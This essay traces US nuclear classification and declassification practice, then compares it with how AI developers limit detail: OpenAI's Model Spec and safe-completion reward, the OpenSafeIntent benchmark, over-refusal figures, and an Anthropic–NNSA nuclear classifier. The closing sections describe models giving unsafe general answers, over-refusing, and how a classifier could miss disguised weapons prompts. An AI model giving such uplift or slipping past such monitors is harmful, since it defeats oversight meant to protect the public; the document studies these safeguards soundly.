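The objections drew attention to the material the department wanted removed. After Broad's report, the book ranked first in several Amazon categories. Ford remarked that nothing makes a thing more interesting than a government warning that it is dangerous, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kenneth W. Ford, hydrogen bomb physicist, educator, and author, has died* (2026). Broad also told readers which scientific idea the objections seemed to center on. The department had given Ford an exact list of what it considered secret, and relied on him not to share it.

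### When silence protects something

Wellerstein thinks the department objected more to who had written the book than to what it contained. He was not a neutral observer, since he had helped Ford find sources and had once worked for the institute Ford directed, but a good precedent supports his view. *Scientific American* published Hans Bethe's censored article in 1950, a month after one on the same subject by Louis Ridenour, who had no connection with nuclear weapons work. The Commission cut a basic technical point from Bethe's article that was already in Ridenour's. An adversary could have learned from Bethe's version that the government's scientists had found no easier way to build the bomb, whereas Ridenour's was only an outsider's opinion.

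The argument works for Bethe because he had current inside knowledge and his words might have settled a real doubt for the adversary. It works less well for much of Ford's material. Anyone could estimate the size of the device from the official photograph, so cutting the figure protected almost nothing. If people with clearances had already published an idea, with or without permission, little doubt remained. Richard Garwin, a main architect of the bomb, told Broad that he recalled nothing in the book's history that others had not already stated with reasonable authority, though he did not encourage people to discuss such things.

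Ford's reply that some ideas were widely discussed is weaker, because outsiders can repeat a mistake for decades and an insider's agreement could still help a reader choose between accounts. His departure from weapons work in 1953 also matters little, since a country trying to build its first hydrogen bomb might want to know exactly what worked in 1952. Writing "reportedly" was a sensible compromise where he knew something only from public sources. It kept the information and made clear that he was not vouching for it, though some readers would still suspect that he knew more.

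His reviewers may have had little freedom to make such distinctions. Wellerstein points out that they had to follow their guide, even where it covered material in a history published twenty years earlier. Changing the guide would have been the better remedy. The current rule requires the department to review its guides at least every five years.

Silence does the most harm when it keeps an informed person out of a public argument. James Doyle, who worked at one of the government's nuclear laboratories, wrote an article criticizing the political theories behind the nuclear arms race and defending the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2014), the laboratory's security staff reviewed the article and declared it unclassified. After publication, officials said it contained classified information. Doyle lost pay and his clearance, and in July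 2014 he lost his job.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the article really contained a secret, because the no-comment policy bars staff from telling them which passage is classified. This prevents confirmation, but it also makes a mistaken accusation hard to expose. People with access to Restricted Data can formally challenge a classification, but under the Code of Federal Regulations the final appeal goes to another Energy Department official.

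## What declassification reviews released, kept and regretted

A declassification review can examine topics or documents. If the bank's manager decides that clerks may name the vault's lock model, he has reviewed a topic, and he changes the entry in the guide. The old memos that mention the model stay locked up until someone has read each one, because some also give the opening hours, which are still secret. A mistake about a topic can release a whole kind of information, while a mistake about a memo usually releases only that memo.

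### Weighing release against risk

Richard Tolman's committee carried out the first review of topics in November 1945. Its seven members were all scientists, and most ran a branch of the bomb project. Quist doubts that any later classification committee had as much expertise.

The committee weighed its reasons for release, mostly scientific and technical progress, against harm to security, diplomacy and patents. It also considered the objection that a release might divide credit unfairly among scientists, but dropped it.

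The committee gave these criteria no fixed weights. It expected their importance to change as reviewers gained experience, knowledge and technology advanced, and the international situation changed, so it treated a refusal as provisional.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was less flexible. It allowed publication only without "adversely affecting" security, and almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. James Beckerley, the Commission's second Director of Classification, said it was hard to conclude that a release would have no such effect. The Commission weighed the benefits of release anyway. In 1950 it said that weapons information should stay secret and that basic science should be free unless it related directly to weapons. For most information between those categories, it asked whether release would help the American program more than a potential enemy's.

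The 1954 Act, which permits release without "undue risk," brought the law closer to this practice. Suppose naming the lock's model would help burglars slightly and insurers a great deal. The 1946 wording would require the manager to refuse, while the 1954 wording would let him decide whether the risk was worth taking. A 1974 Commission policy statement ranked slowing hostile nations above advancing American progress. This leaned further toward secrecy than the Commission's 1950 question had, even though the legal test had become more permissive.

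### The first thirty years of releases

Releases began slowly, with about 500 documents by the end of 1946. After the 1954 Act opened nuclear power to private companies, the Commission brought scientists and engineers to Oak Ridge to go through reports the new industry might want. Thirty-five of them reviewed 30,773 Secret reports in 1955 and early 1956. The Commission declassified about 35 percent and lowered another 28 percent to Confidential. In 1957 a second group reviewed 18,677 more, and the Commission declassified almost half.

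According to Energy Department figures that Quist cites, the government had declassified all the basic science by 1953 and everything on civilian nuclear power by 1959. It moved more slowly on subjects closer to the bomb. By 1989 it had released about half of the information on isotope separation, a branch of material production, and by 1993 about half of that on weapons technology. It isn't clear how anyone would count half of the information on a subject, so these figures are more useful as a ranking than as measurements.

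*Overclassification* means keeping information secret when it doesn't need to be, or at a higher level than it needs. The release rates at Oak Ridge are a poor measure of it. Many of the reports were probably rightly secret when they were written, and became releasable only when the Commission issued a less restrictive guide in July 1955. The Commission had also chosen reports of commercial interest, which were more likely than most to pass review.

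Old secrets also accumulated because their classification never expired automatically. The National Academies found in the mid-1990s that about 5,000 people at the department and its contractors could classify a document. No law required a general review afterwards, and each document kept its original status until someone decided to change it.

The largest review began in 1971, when the controversy over the Pentagon Papers prompted the Commission to check whether it was keeping documents secret needlessly. By 1978 reviewers had gone through about 2.8 million documents and declassified 52 percent. In early 1973 about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents at Los Alamos in 33 days. If all of them worked every day, each reviewed about 470 documents a day, or roughly one a minute. The Commission had dropped its usual requirement for a second review, and some reviewers judged papers outside their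 own fields.

In May 1978, a year before the similar find during the *Progressive* case, a member of the public found a weapons report in the open section of the Los Alamos library. A reviewer had declassified it by mistake. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, then reported that 6 percent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. It had checked only about two-thirds of 30 boxes, so that figure may not hold for the rest. The department put the error rate for the whole program at between 1 and 3 percent, or about 15,000 to 44,000 documents.

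In 1979 the department decided to protect everything the program had declassified as if it were still secret until someone reviewed it again. It estimated that the original reviewers had been right about at least 97 percent of those documents. In the mistaken releases, reviewers had misapplied the guides, so the information had legally never lost its classification.

### The Openness Initiative

In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began the Openness Initiative, a program to release information and reform classification after the Cold War. According to the Department of Energy, she disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret, including some that released radiation into the environment. She also released figures on nuclear material production and information about fusion energy.

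The department called this the largest declassification in its history. Quist thinks that may be true by volume, but that the Smyth Report was probably more valuable to a country seeking a weapon. This suggests that a government can release a great deal at little risk. For example, people living near a test site had good reason to want the list of secret tests, but it would have been much less useful to a bomb designer.

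The initiative also sped up answers under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. In June 1994, 82 of the department's open requests dated from the 1980s, and by the end of the year it had closed all but two of them. But new requests more than doubled in the second half of the year, and headquarters still had 727 open requests the following February, down from 812 in June. The National Academies add that closing a request did not necessarily mean supplying the document.

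In 1947 and 1948, Commission officials told classification staff not to declassify documents about radiation experiments that the Manhattan Project had conducted on people. A federal advisory committee reported in 1995 that the officials' reasons included "public relations," possible lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment." Quist thinks officials may well have used similar reasons in later years. These officials were protecting themselves and their programs from criticism, whereas ordinary overclassification comes from overestimating a danger to the country. The department had declassified all its data on human experiments by the time it began its general review of classification policy in 1995.

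### The Fundamental Classification Policy Review

That review produced the 1997 panel report. In February 1995 the department asked Albert Narath to lead a group to go through its hundreds of guides and decide which information still needed protection and which the public should have.

About 50 people, all with security clearances, took part in seven working groups. The public could comment in writing or at open meetings, and asked mainly for health and environmental data, the size of the weapons stockpile and faster processing. Most commenters agreed that critical design information should stay secret. Each working group met for only four to six days, mostly to revise drafts by the department's own declassification office. Quist remarks that a skeptic might think this made major changes to the drafts less likely.

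Until then, the department's policy had been to balance four aims: defense and nonproliferation, peaceful uses of atomic energy, safety and environmental information, and help for American business. The panel wanted classification to rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason." It noted that nobody would then have to show a benefit to justify a release.

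Suppose someone asks what color the vault's carpet is. If the bank weighs benefits against risks, a cautious clerk may refuse to answer because the information benefits nobody. Under the panel's principle, the bank has to answer unless it can explain how the information would help a burglar.

Quist complains that only four of the panel's 21 principles resemble statements of policy, by which he seems to mean ones that put one goal ahead of another. He doesn't count this one, but it matters because it determines who has to give a reason.

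The panel proposed 62 topics for declassification. Its public chapters describe several proposed releases:

- Everything about an Army program of small nuclear power plants, none of which still operated.
- Production and dismantlement records for weapon types that the military had retired and dismantled.
- The size of the country's surplus of nuclear material, which was now so large that secrecy served little purpose.
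- The simple fact that a particular material was present at a particular site, because secrecy about this had greatly complicated waste disposal.

The review recommended little change to the secrecy of weapon design. It also kept the total stock of one material secret. The material decays fairly quickly and the United States had stopped making it in 1988, so the figure might eventually reveal a weakness if production did not restart.

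The panel wanted stronger protection for 137 topics. Members of the public had already suggested putting "high fences" around the most sensitive subjects and releasing much of the rest. The panel thought this had become practical because the weapons complex had shrunk, so fewer people needed access to fewer secrets. It proposed more thorough background checks, a stricter need-to-know rule and better physical security.

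The department could create a new label for the 137 topics or raise them to Top Secret. A new label would work only if other agencies recognized it, and Top Secret procedures would be a burden, especially on computers. Either way, older documents on these topics would be wrongly marked until someone reviewed them. The panel also warned officials against declassifying information and then relying on the weaker controls for sensitive unclassified material, since a determined adversary could get past them.

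### Which recommendations took effect

The National Academies had reached similar conclusions in 1995. According to Quist's summary, they wanted strict security around a few narrow areas and less elsewhere, with the burden of proof on anyone arguing for secrecy. They said officials should classify information only if the damage from disclosure demonstrably outweighed both the public benefit and the cost of keeping it secret. They also asked the department to review old documents systematically and to adopt a binding regulation against abuse, after first publishing it for comment.

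The department adopted that last recommendation in the late 1990s by issuing Part 1045, which bans using secrecy to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. The current rule also bans classifying in cases of significant doubt, which partly matches the Academies' burden of proof. Quist objects that this burden and the Academies' balancing test seem inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, which makes everything in its definition secret from the start. But the Act also requires officials to release whatever they can publish without undue risk, and it doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof.

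The Department of Energy made mixed progress in reviewing old documents. It had 2 large reviews under way in 1994 and 20 by February 1997. Its current rule sets a deadline for reviewing classification guides, but says only that agencies "should" periodically review old documents likely to interest the public.

After the 1997 report, the department removed many topics from the guides, most of them on the panel's direct advice. Quist adds that the department released some topics the panel had only marked for further study, sometimes without studying them adequately. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the 137 sensitive topics got the stronger protection intended for them, because the list is still secret.

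The panel had less success with its three main requests to Congress. It wanted Restricted Data to cover only what the Secretary of Energy designated, which would have ended the born secret doctrine. It also wanted a power to reclassify information and an end to the category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, information in this category is still secret. It mostly concerns the military use of weapons, such as their numbers and locations, and the Energy and Defense Departments must agree before releasing any of it. According to the panel, two earlier studies had made the same three recommendations. The current rule still defines Restricted Data as "all data" in its fields, and Formerly Restricted Data still exists.

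### Releases that officials could not take back

The request for authority to reclassify information came partly from experience with fuel reprocessing, which serves both civilian power and weapons programs. During the 1950s the Commission declassified nearly everything in the field, including practical technology as well as basic chemistry, to help the power industry.

Officials worried more about the field as concern about the spread of nuclear weapons grew. They had no clear legal power to make the released information secret again, so they put newer developments under the weaker controls for sensitive unclassified information. The Department of Energy's 1997 panel thought these controls mostly did nothing to stop the spread and sometimes kept cleanup technology from people who could have used it.

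The panel argued that a power to reclassify would make officials more willing to release information, because they could correct a mistake. Officials probably would be more willing, but they might be wrong to rely on reclassification. Withdrawing a report that hardly anyone has read may keep most of its contents secret, but once foreign engineers have copies, reclassifying it mainly restricts people subject to American law. The United States had declassified much of the technical information it presented at an international conference in Geneva in 1955, and no change in the law could have made that information secret again.

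The current rule still gives officials no general power to reclassify a topic they properly declassified, but it does give them some narrower powers. Reviewers can correct a document that someone wrongly marked as unclassified. Officials can move Formerly Restricted Data, which was classified all along, back into Restricted Data. The Director can also classify new information in a field that is already open, unless that information has spread widely in published sources.

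This last power is the most useful of the three because it covers improvements that other countries may not have yet. It can't undo the releases of the 1950s, and the rule still presumes that most fuel reprocessing technology is unclassified.

Delaying a release can also do permanent harm. Someone who took part in a radiation experiment in 1946 and died in 1980 could not benefit from the releases of the 1990s.

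### The page-by-page search

A 1995 executive order required agencies to declassify most historically valuable records once they were 25 years old. To meet the deadline, some agencies declassified hundreds of thousands of pages after reading only a sample. Quist reports that nuclear secrets were released by mistake as a result, including some in documents that were clearly marked.

Congress responded in October 1998 with a section of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (1998). Agencies now had to check old records page by page for nuclear secrets before declassifying them, unless the records were "highly unlikely" to contain any. An amendment the next year extended the search to records that were already public.

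The Department of Energy (1999) reported the first results and then sent Congress regular updates. Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Some 2006 Leftovers* summarize two of those updates. The rates in the last column are calculated from the other figures.

| Report to Congress | Pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Rate |
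|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1999 (Department of Energy) | 948,000 | 14,890 | 1 in 64 |
| Third, 2001 (Department of Energy) | 100 million | 840 | 1 in 119,000 |
| Twelfth (Department of Energy) | 1.28 million | 574 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Twenty-first, 2006 (Department of Energy) | 2.59 million | 9 | 1 in 288,000 |
| Twenty-second, 2006 (Aftergood) | 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| Twenty-third, 2006 (Federation of American Scientists) | 719,040 | 38 | 1 in 19,000 |

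The first rate comes from a report on groups of files in which officials already knew of mistaken releases, so it is not a general error rate. The later rates also varied widely, probably because some collections were much more likely than others to contain secrets. By about 2002 the department had examined 184 million pages and found 654 documents containing nuclear secrets. By August 2006 the totals were 204 million pages and 2,766 documents, so the last 20 million pages yielded about three times as many documents as the first 184 million. Reviewers may have surveyed most records quickly and then read the suspicious ones closely.

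By then the search had cost nearly $22 million and removed 6,640 pages from public access, according to *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006). That is about one in every 31,000 pages examined. Aftergood quotes Burr's estimate that the search cost 9 cents for each page examined, but the totals give nearly 11 cents, and about $3,300 for each page withdrawn.

Whether that was worth paying depends on what the withdrawn pages contained. The Department of Energy argued in 1999 that official documents are especially valuable to other countries because they can confirm information from elsewhere, and that older weapons are often simpler and so easier to copy. These are good reasons to look for design information, but most of the withdrawn pages contained Formerly Restricted Data, such as where the United States had once kept its weapons. Burr also found that officials reviewing other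 old documents had blacked out the number of American missiles in the 1960s and 1970s, which four Secretaries of Defense had reported publicly at the time.

The department's first report found only one case with compelling evidence that someone had obtained and used the released secrets. A researcher had used information about weapons deployed in a foreign country in the early 1950s. This is weak evidence that the other releases were harmless, since a foreign weapons program would not announce what it had found. Still, Burr doubted that an adversary would have found the few sensitive pages among so many others, and thought better guidelines would have let reviewers concentrate on those pages.

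The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) went further, citing the tiny rate in the twenty-first report as a sign that the program would accept no risk at all, while historians' access to the National Archives remained disrupted. One low rate was weak evidence, and the next report found secrets at about 450 times that rate. The total cost and the kind of information withdrawn are better evidence for the complaint. Quist also thought that large reviews could rarely avoid all errors without great expense, and that the government should expect some secrets to be released by mistake.

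The search requirement is still law. In December 2025 Congress moved it to another part of the U.S. Code, where *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* keeps the page-by-page rule and its exception. The department must now report mistaken releases every two years.

The duty to review classification guides every five years would lapse if Part 1045 expired under the pending proposal. The proposal follows an April 2025 executive order that required the Department of Energy to put expiry dates on many of its regulations, generally after one year. The department proposed an expiry date five years out for Part 1045 because the rule helps protect classified information. Without the rule, the Atomic Energy Act would still require officials to keep looking for information they could release, but they would have no deadline for reviewing the guides.

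## How AI developers grade the detail of an answer

An AI developer has to decide how its model should answer questions that nobody has asked yet, whereas a reviewer has a finished document to work from. Developers write rules for their models, train the models to follow them, and monitor conversations for cases the training didn't handle.

### What the published rules say

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. The Model Spec does not aim to ban topics. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it endorsed "intellectual freedom," the idea that people should be able to explore and debate ideas, however controversial.

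In the October 2025 version of its instructions to its models, OpenAI (2025) tells them not to give "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, a model should give only "neutral, factual information" and leave out detailed instructions, calculations and any "strategic insights" that would add to the danger. In OpenAI's example, a model may give a general overview of an illegal drug, its dangers and the law, but not a recipe with exact quantities.

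Steps and calculations are fairly easy to recognize. A strategic insight is harder to recognize because it may contain neither. For example, someone who tells a burglar that a vault has an excellent door but a thin back wall has shown him where to break in without giving him any instructions or numbers. The Energy Department's 1997 panel had the same problem in mind when it wanted to protect the "key features" that make a process practical.

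The rule is stricter about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it covers "any steps" toward making or obtaining them. That could mean only detailed steps, since the previous sentence is about those, or it could include a rough outline. If it includes outlines, OpenAI's models might have to withhold some things that the US government lets anyone publish, because the Energy Department presumes that a general description of a production process is unclassified.

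Neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the rule, and OpenAI makes no exception for historical or educational questions. It lets a model translate or summarize restricted text that the user supplies, reasoning that this adds little risk because the user already has the information. But the model may not fill gaps in the text, correct it or make it more precise. This is close to Quist's distinction between a clerk who only arranges existing information and an editor who adds something of substance.

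Under the Spec, the model should also refuse to help a user who reveals a criminal purpose, even with information it would give someone else. For example, if a user says he is going to rob a bank, the model should not give him even an encyclopedia-level explanation of time locks. OpenAI's reason is that helping him would implicitly endorse the robbery, whether or not the information provided any uplift. When the purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume good intentions, and it should never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse.

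OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values, including minimizing harm, and models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A model needs judgment to foresee those consequences, even if it can follow firm boundaries as rules.

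The change is probably smaller than it sounds. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI's "red lines," which include never letting its models help create biological or nuclear weapons, had not changed. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness when setting a threshold of detail. For instance, a bank can obviously mention that it has a time lock but not when the lock opens, so a more useful example would address whether it may name the lock's model.

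Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "rules of action" with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the October revision if anything widened the contrast. John Manley drew a similar contrast in 1946 between a guide that covers every point and one that gives competent people a basis for judgment. A model trained to use judgment may handle unforeseen questions better, but outsiders will find it harder to predict where it will stop explaining.

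Published rules are only statements of intent. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes that OpenAI admits its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec," so the only way to learn how well they follow it is to test them.

### Training a model to answer in general terms

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply in full with a risky prompt or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the approach that replaced this. The paper illustrates the problem with the earlier approach using o3, an older OpenAI model, which received two requests for the same technical information. It refused the one that sounded malicious and fully answered the other, although the information would have been equally useful to a criminal in either case.

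The new method, *safe completion*, judges the answer rather than the prompt. OpenAI first rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which had depended on whether a prompt seemed to ask for advice or instructions. The new policy depends on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action," which is effectively a test of uplift. Procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and help with ideas can all lower that barrier. A question about how car thieves work, for instance, now gets a broad overview of commonly known methods. A user who states a harmful purpose still gets a refusal.

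Training then has two stages, and in the first the model learns from examples. For each category of risk, such as privacy or illicit behavior, OpenAI has an internal specification that defines which answers are safe. These specifications work much like classification guides, while the Model Spec is closer to a statement of general policy. To produce an example, the researchers give a model a prompt and the relevant specification. They tell it to consult the specification and choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. A second model discards unsafe results. The researchers then remove the specification from the prompts and train the new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to reason about the rules without being shown them.

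The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. One AI grader gives each answer a safety score, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for borderline cases. A helpfulness score, *h*, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. The reward is

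r = h × s

Suppose a user asks about the time lock at a particular bank. With invented scores, the possible answers might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal that explains itself and suggests asking the bank | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| A general account of time locks | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The general account plus the model of this lock | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
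| The hours at which this lock opens | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The general account scores highest, so training makes the model more likely to give it. Under the older method, a model that had learned to treat the question as dangerous would have refused to answer.

Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while "strictly" following the safety policy, but the formula is less strict. The answer naming the lock's model would earn a reward of 0.72 and beat the general account if the grader gave it a safety score of 0.9 instead of 0.6. A gain in helpfulness can therefore outweigh a small violation, and the threshold depends on how heavily the grader marks down borderline answers.

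The formula also has no score below zero. A safe answer that helps nobody scores zero, and a definite but minor violation can score the same as instructions for a weapon of mass destruction. Judge Warren thought one kind of mistake could be incomparably worse than another, but the formula does not distinguish between answers that score zero for safety.

### What changed between o3 and GPT-5

The researchers compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 anonymized prompts from ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit behavior, and had an AI grader mark four answers to each. The version trained on safe completion was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones.

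Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, but a model can gain a point just by replacing a bare refusal, which scores 1, with general safety advice, which scores 2.

They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained on safe completion. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But the two models also differed in design, training data and general ability, which may explain part of the gap.

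In a separate grading for severity, an AI grader that had not seen OpenAI's policy sorted the study's answers into four levels of harm, from negligible to high, according to how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely it was. Like Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, these levels are based on harm rather than detail.

On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so its advantage was greater when measured over all 620 prompts. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, safe completion did not change how often the smaller model was safe, but it raised the model's helpfulness by about half a point.

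Human raters broadly agreed with the AI graders. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers safe or borderline safe, against 85 percent of o3's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56 percent of the time and o3's 32 percent, with the rest tied. The raters had a good record on office-type work, and OpenAI deliberately did not show them its policy. Their ratings are therefore a fair sample of what careful members of the public think is dangerous, but judging uplift takes a specialist who can recognize the one sentence that would help a weapons program.

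OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and GPT-5 is no longer its newest model. But the company has kept the method. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report from October, still has a section on safe completions and a separate one for users under 18.

### When a general answer is still unsafe

Safe completion assumes that a model can make an answer safe by making it less specific. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption independently and found that it often fails.

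Their benchmark, or standard set of test questions, has 115 groups of prompts. Each group contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, at the same level of difficulty and detail, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. In a group about bank vaults, a manager might ask why her time lock keeps opening late, an unidentified person might ask what makes time locks open at the wrong hour, and a burglar might ask how to make one do so. If a model handles the three questions differently, the reason should be their apparent purpose.

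One AI model wrote the 805 prompts, a second checked them, and four computer science students confirmed that nearly all matched their labels. The researchers then tested 20 models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The two safety scores are mean safety, the share of all answers that were safe, and triplet safety, the share of groups in which a model answered all three versions safely. A model that failed on exactly one version in every group would have a mean safety of 67 percent and a triplet safety of zero. GPT-5.4 and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, so its failures were concentrated in fewer groups.

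The researchers also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. These are averages over the 20 models:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Share of these judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the topic the user asked about | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

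Refusals made up the remaining 2 percent or so. Multiplying the columns suggests that about a third of all answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe, and that more than a third of those unsafe answers were general discussions.

Uppaal and colleagues explain that a general answer can still reveal how something works, where it is weak or which strategy is worth trying. They recommend changing the task instead of making the answer more general. If a user asks what makes time locks open at the wrong hour, a model could explain how a bank should have its locks serviced, in as much detail as the user likes. OpenAI's reward already encourages some of this by giving credit for safe alternatives.

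General answers have a higher failure rate than direct ones in the table, but this does not show that they are more dangerous, because the models chose how to answer each prompt. They may have given direct answers mostly to questions that looked harmless and general answers to questions that looked dangerous. Models may also have found a safer version of the task mainly where an obvious one existed. A fairer test would have each model answer every prompt in all three ways. Even without that test, a 58 percent failure rate is enough to show that leaving out the steps does not reliably make an answer safe.

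Models were most consistently safe when users asked for plans or procedures and much less so when users asked for explanations or troubleshooting. Training seems to have made them treat a numbered list of instructions as a warning sign, but they are worse at detecting when an explanation reveals the critical information. A rule about "actionable steps" may have contributed to this difference.

Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. For each task, the researchers gave the models five versions of the dual-use prompt that meant the same thing. On average, models answered all five safely in 53 percent of cases and all five unsafely in 21 percent. In 25 percent, they answered some versions safely and others unsafely. Two human reviewers can also disagree about a document, but a single reviewer would rarely change a decision because a word was replaced with a synonym.

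To find out why models failed, the researchers showed each one the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked whether each prompt called for a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. Some models mostly chose a full answer, so they had not detected the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer, although they had not limited their original answers. A clearer rule might help the first group. The second group can apparently apply the rule when asked, but needs training to follow it when answering, or a separate check on its output.

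Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, also judged which answers were unsafe. It was least reliable on dual-use prompts, where its harm ratings differed from those of human raters by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while the humans differed from one another by 0.56. Nearly all of its errors were in the same direction, which the paper reports as negative. By the usual convention, that would mean the grader was too lenient and the true rates of unsafe answers were higher. However, the human raters checked only one model's answers, and they were students rather than experts in dangerous technologies.

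### How often models refuse too much

A model can also be too cautious. *Over-refusal*, the chatbot equivalent of overclassification, is the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one. Yuan and colleagues explain that under the old method, a developer worried about biology had to choose between refusing many ordinary research and classroom questions and risking a dangerous answer to some of them. Most of the riskiest biology questions are dual use, so a policy of always complying or always refusing could not get all of them right. Their 620 biology prompts therefore included some that only appeared dangerous.

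Recent models rarely seem to refuse. Only about 2 percent of the answers to OpenSafeIntent's dual-use prompts were refusals. The benchmark also measures *utility*, the same product of safety and helpfulness that OpenAI uses as a reward. On dual-use prompts, the 20 models averaged 0.48 out of 1, and GPT-5.4 scored highest with 0.63. Most of the shortfall came from unsafe answers, which score zero, and little came from excessive caution. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use one.

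For these prompts, developers could still make their models stricter without giving up much. That may not be true for specialists. The prompts were generated by software and cover everyday harms such as fraud, harassment and hacking as well as hazardous substances. A virologist's real questions are more technical, and a general answer that satisfies a student may be useless to her. Some developers therefore offer verified access, which gives vetted users answers that the public doesn't get.

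A model can also serve users poorly even if it rarely refuses. The utility of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers varied by an average of 0.23 across rewordings of the same dual-use question, even when every answer was safe, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5.4. One honest user might get a good explanation while another got a vague one because they phrased the question slightly differently. Neither would know that a better or worse answer existed, whereas an author whose document is censored can see the gaps.

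### A content classifier built from government indicators

Because parts of the government's classification guides are secret, a developer needs official help to know which nuclear answers are dangerous. The tests that Axios reported in 2024 were a first attempt to provide that help. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year probing Claude models in a secure setting. Anthropic and the NNSA then worked with the department's laboratories to build a content classifier, an AI system that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign.

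Because the NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic or see the company's user conversations, it drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Officials have long used similar compromises, such as publishing an upper limit instead of an exact quantity. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results back. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process.

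In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

If there were no false alarms, every error was a concerning prompt that was missed. These errors made up 3.8 percent of all the test prompts and 5.2 percent of the concerning ones, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). The share in real traffic is far lower, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason.

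A test with few benign prompts gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Suppose a test has 300 prompts, about 80 of them benign. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of benign prompts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 80 right. Now suppose the false-alarm rate is only 1 percent, and one nuclear conversation in a thousand is concerning. Out of 100,000 conversations, the classifier would correctly flag about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the rest. It would be right about 99 percent of the time, but more than nine in ten of its flags would be mistakes.

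The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second system that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show that they were harmless. A mistaken flag therefore need not affect the user if the company checks it before acting, whereas a refusal immediately denies the user an answer.

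Anthropic can review the conversations that the classifier flags, but it has no similar way to count the dangerous ones that the classifier misses. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers used deliberately concerning prompts, and someone with a real weapons project would try to look ordinary.

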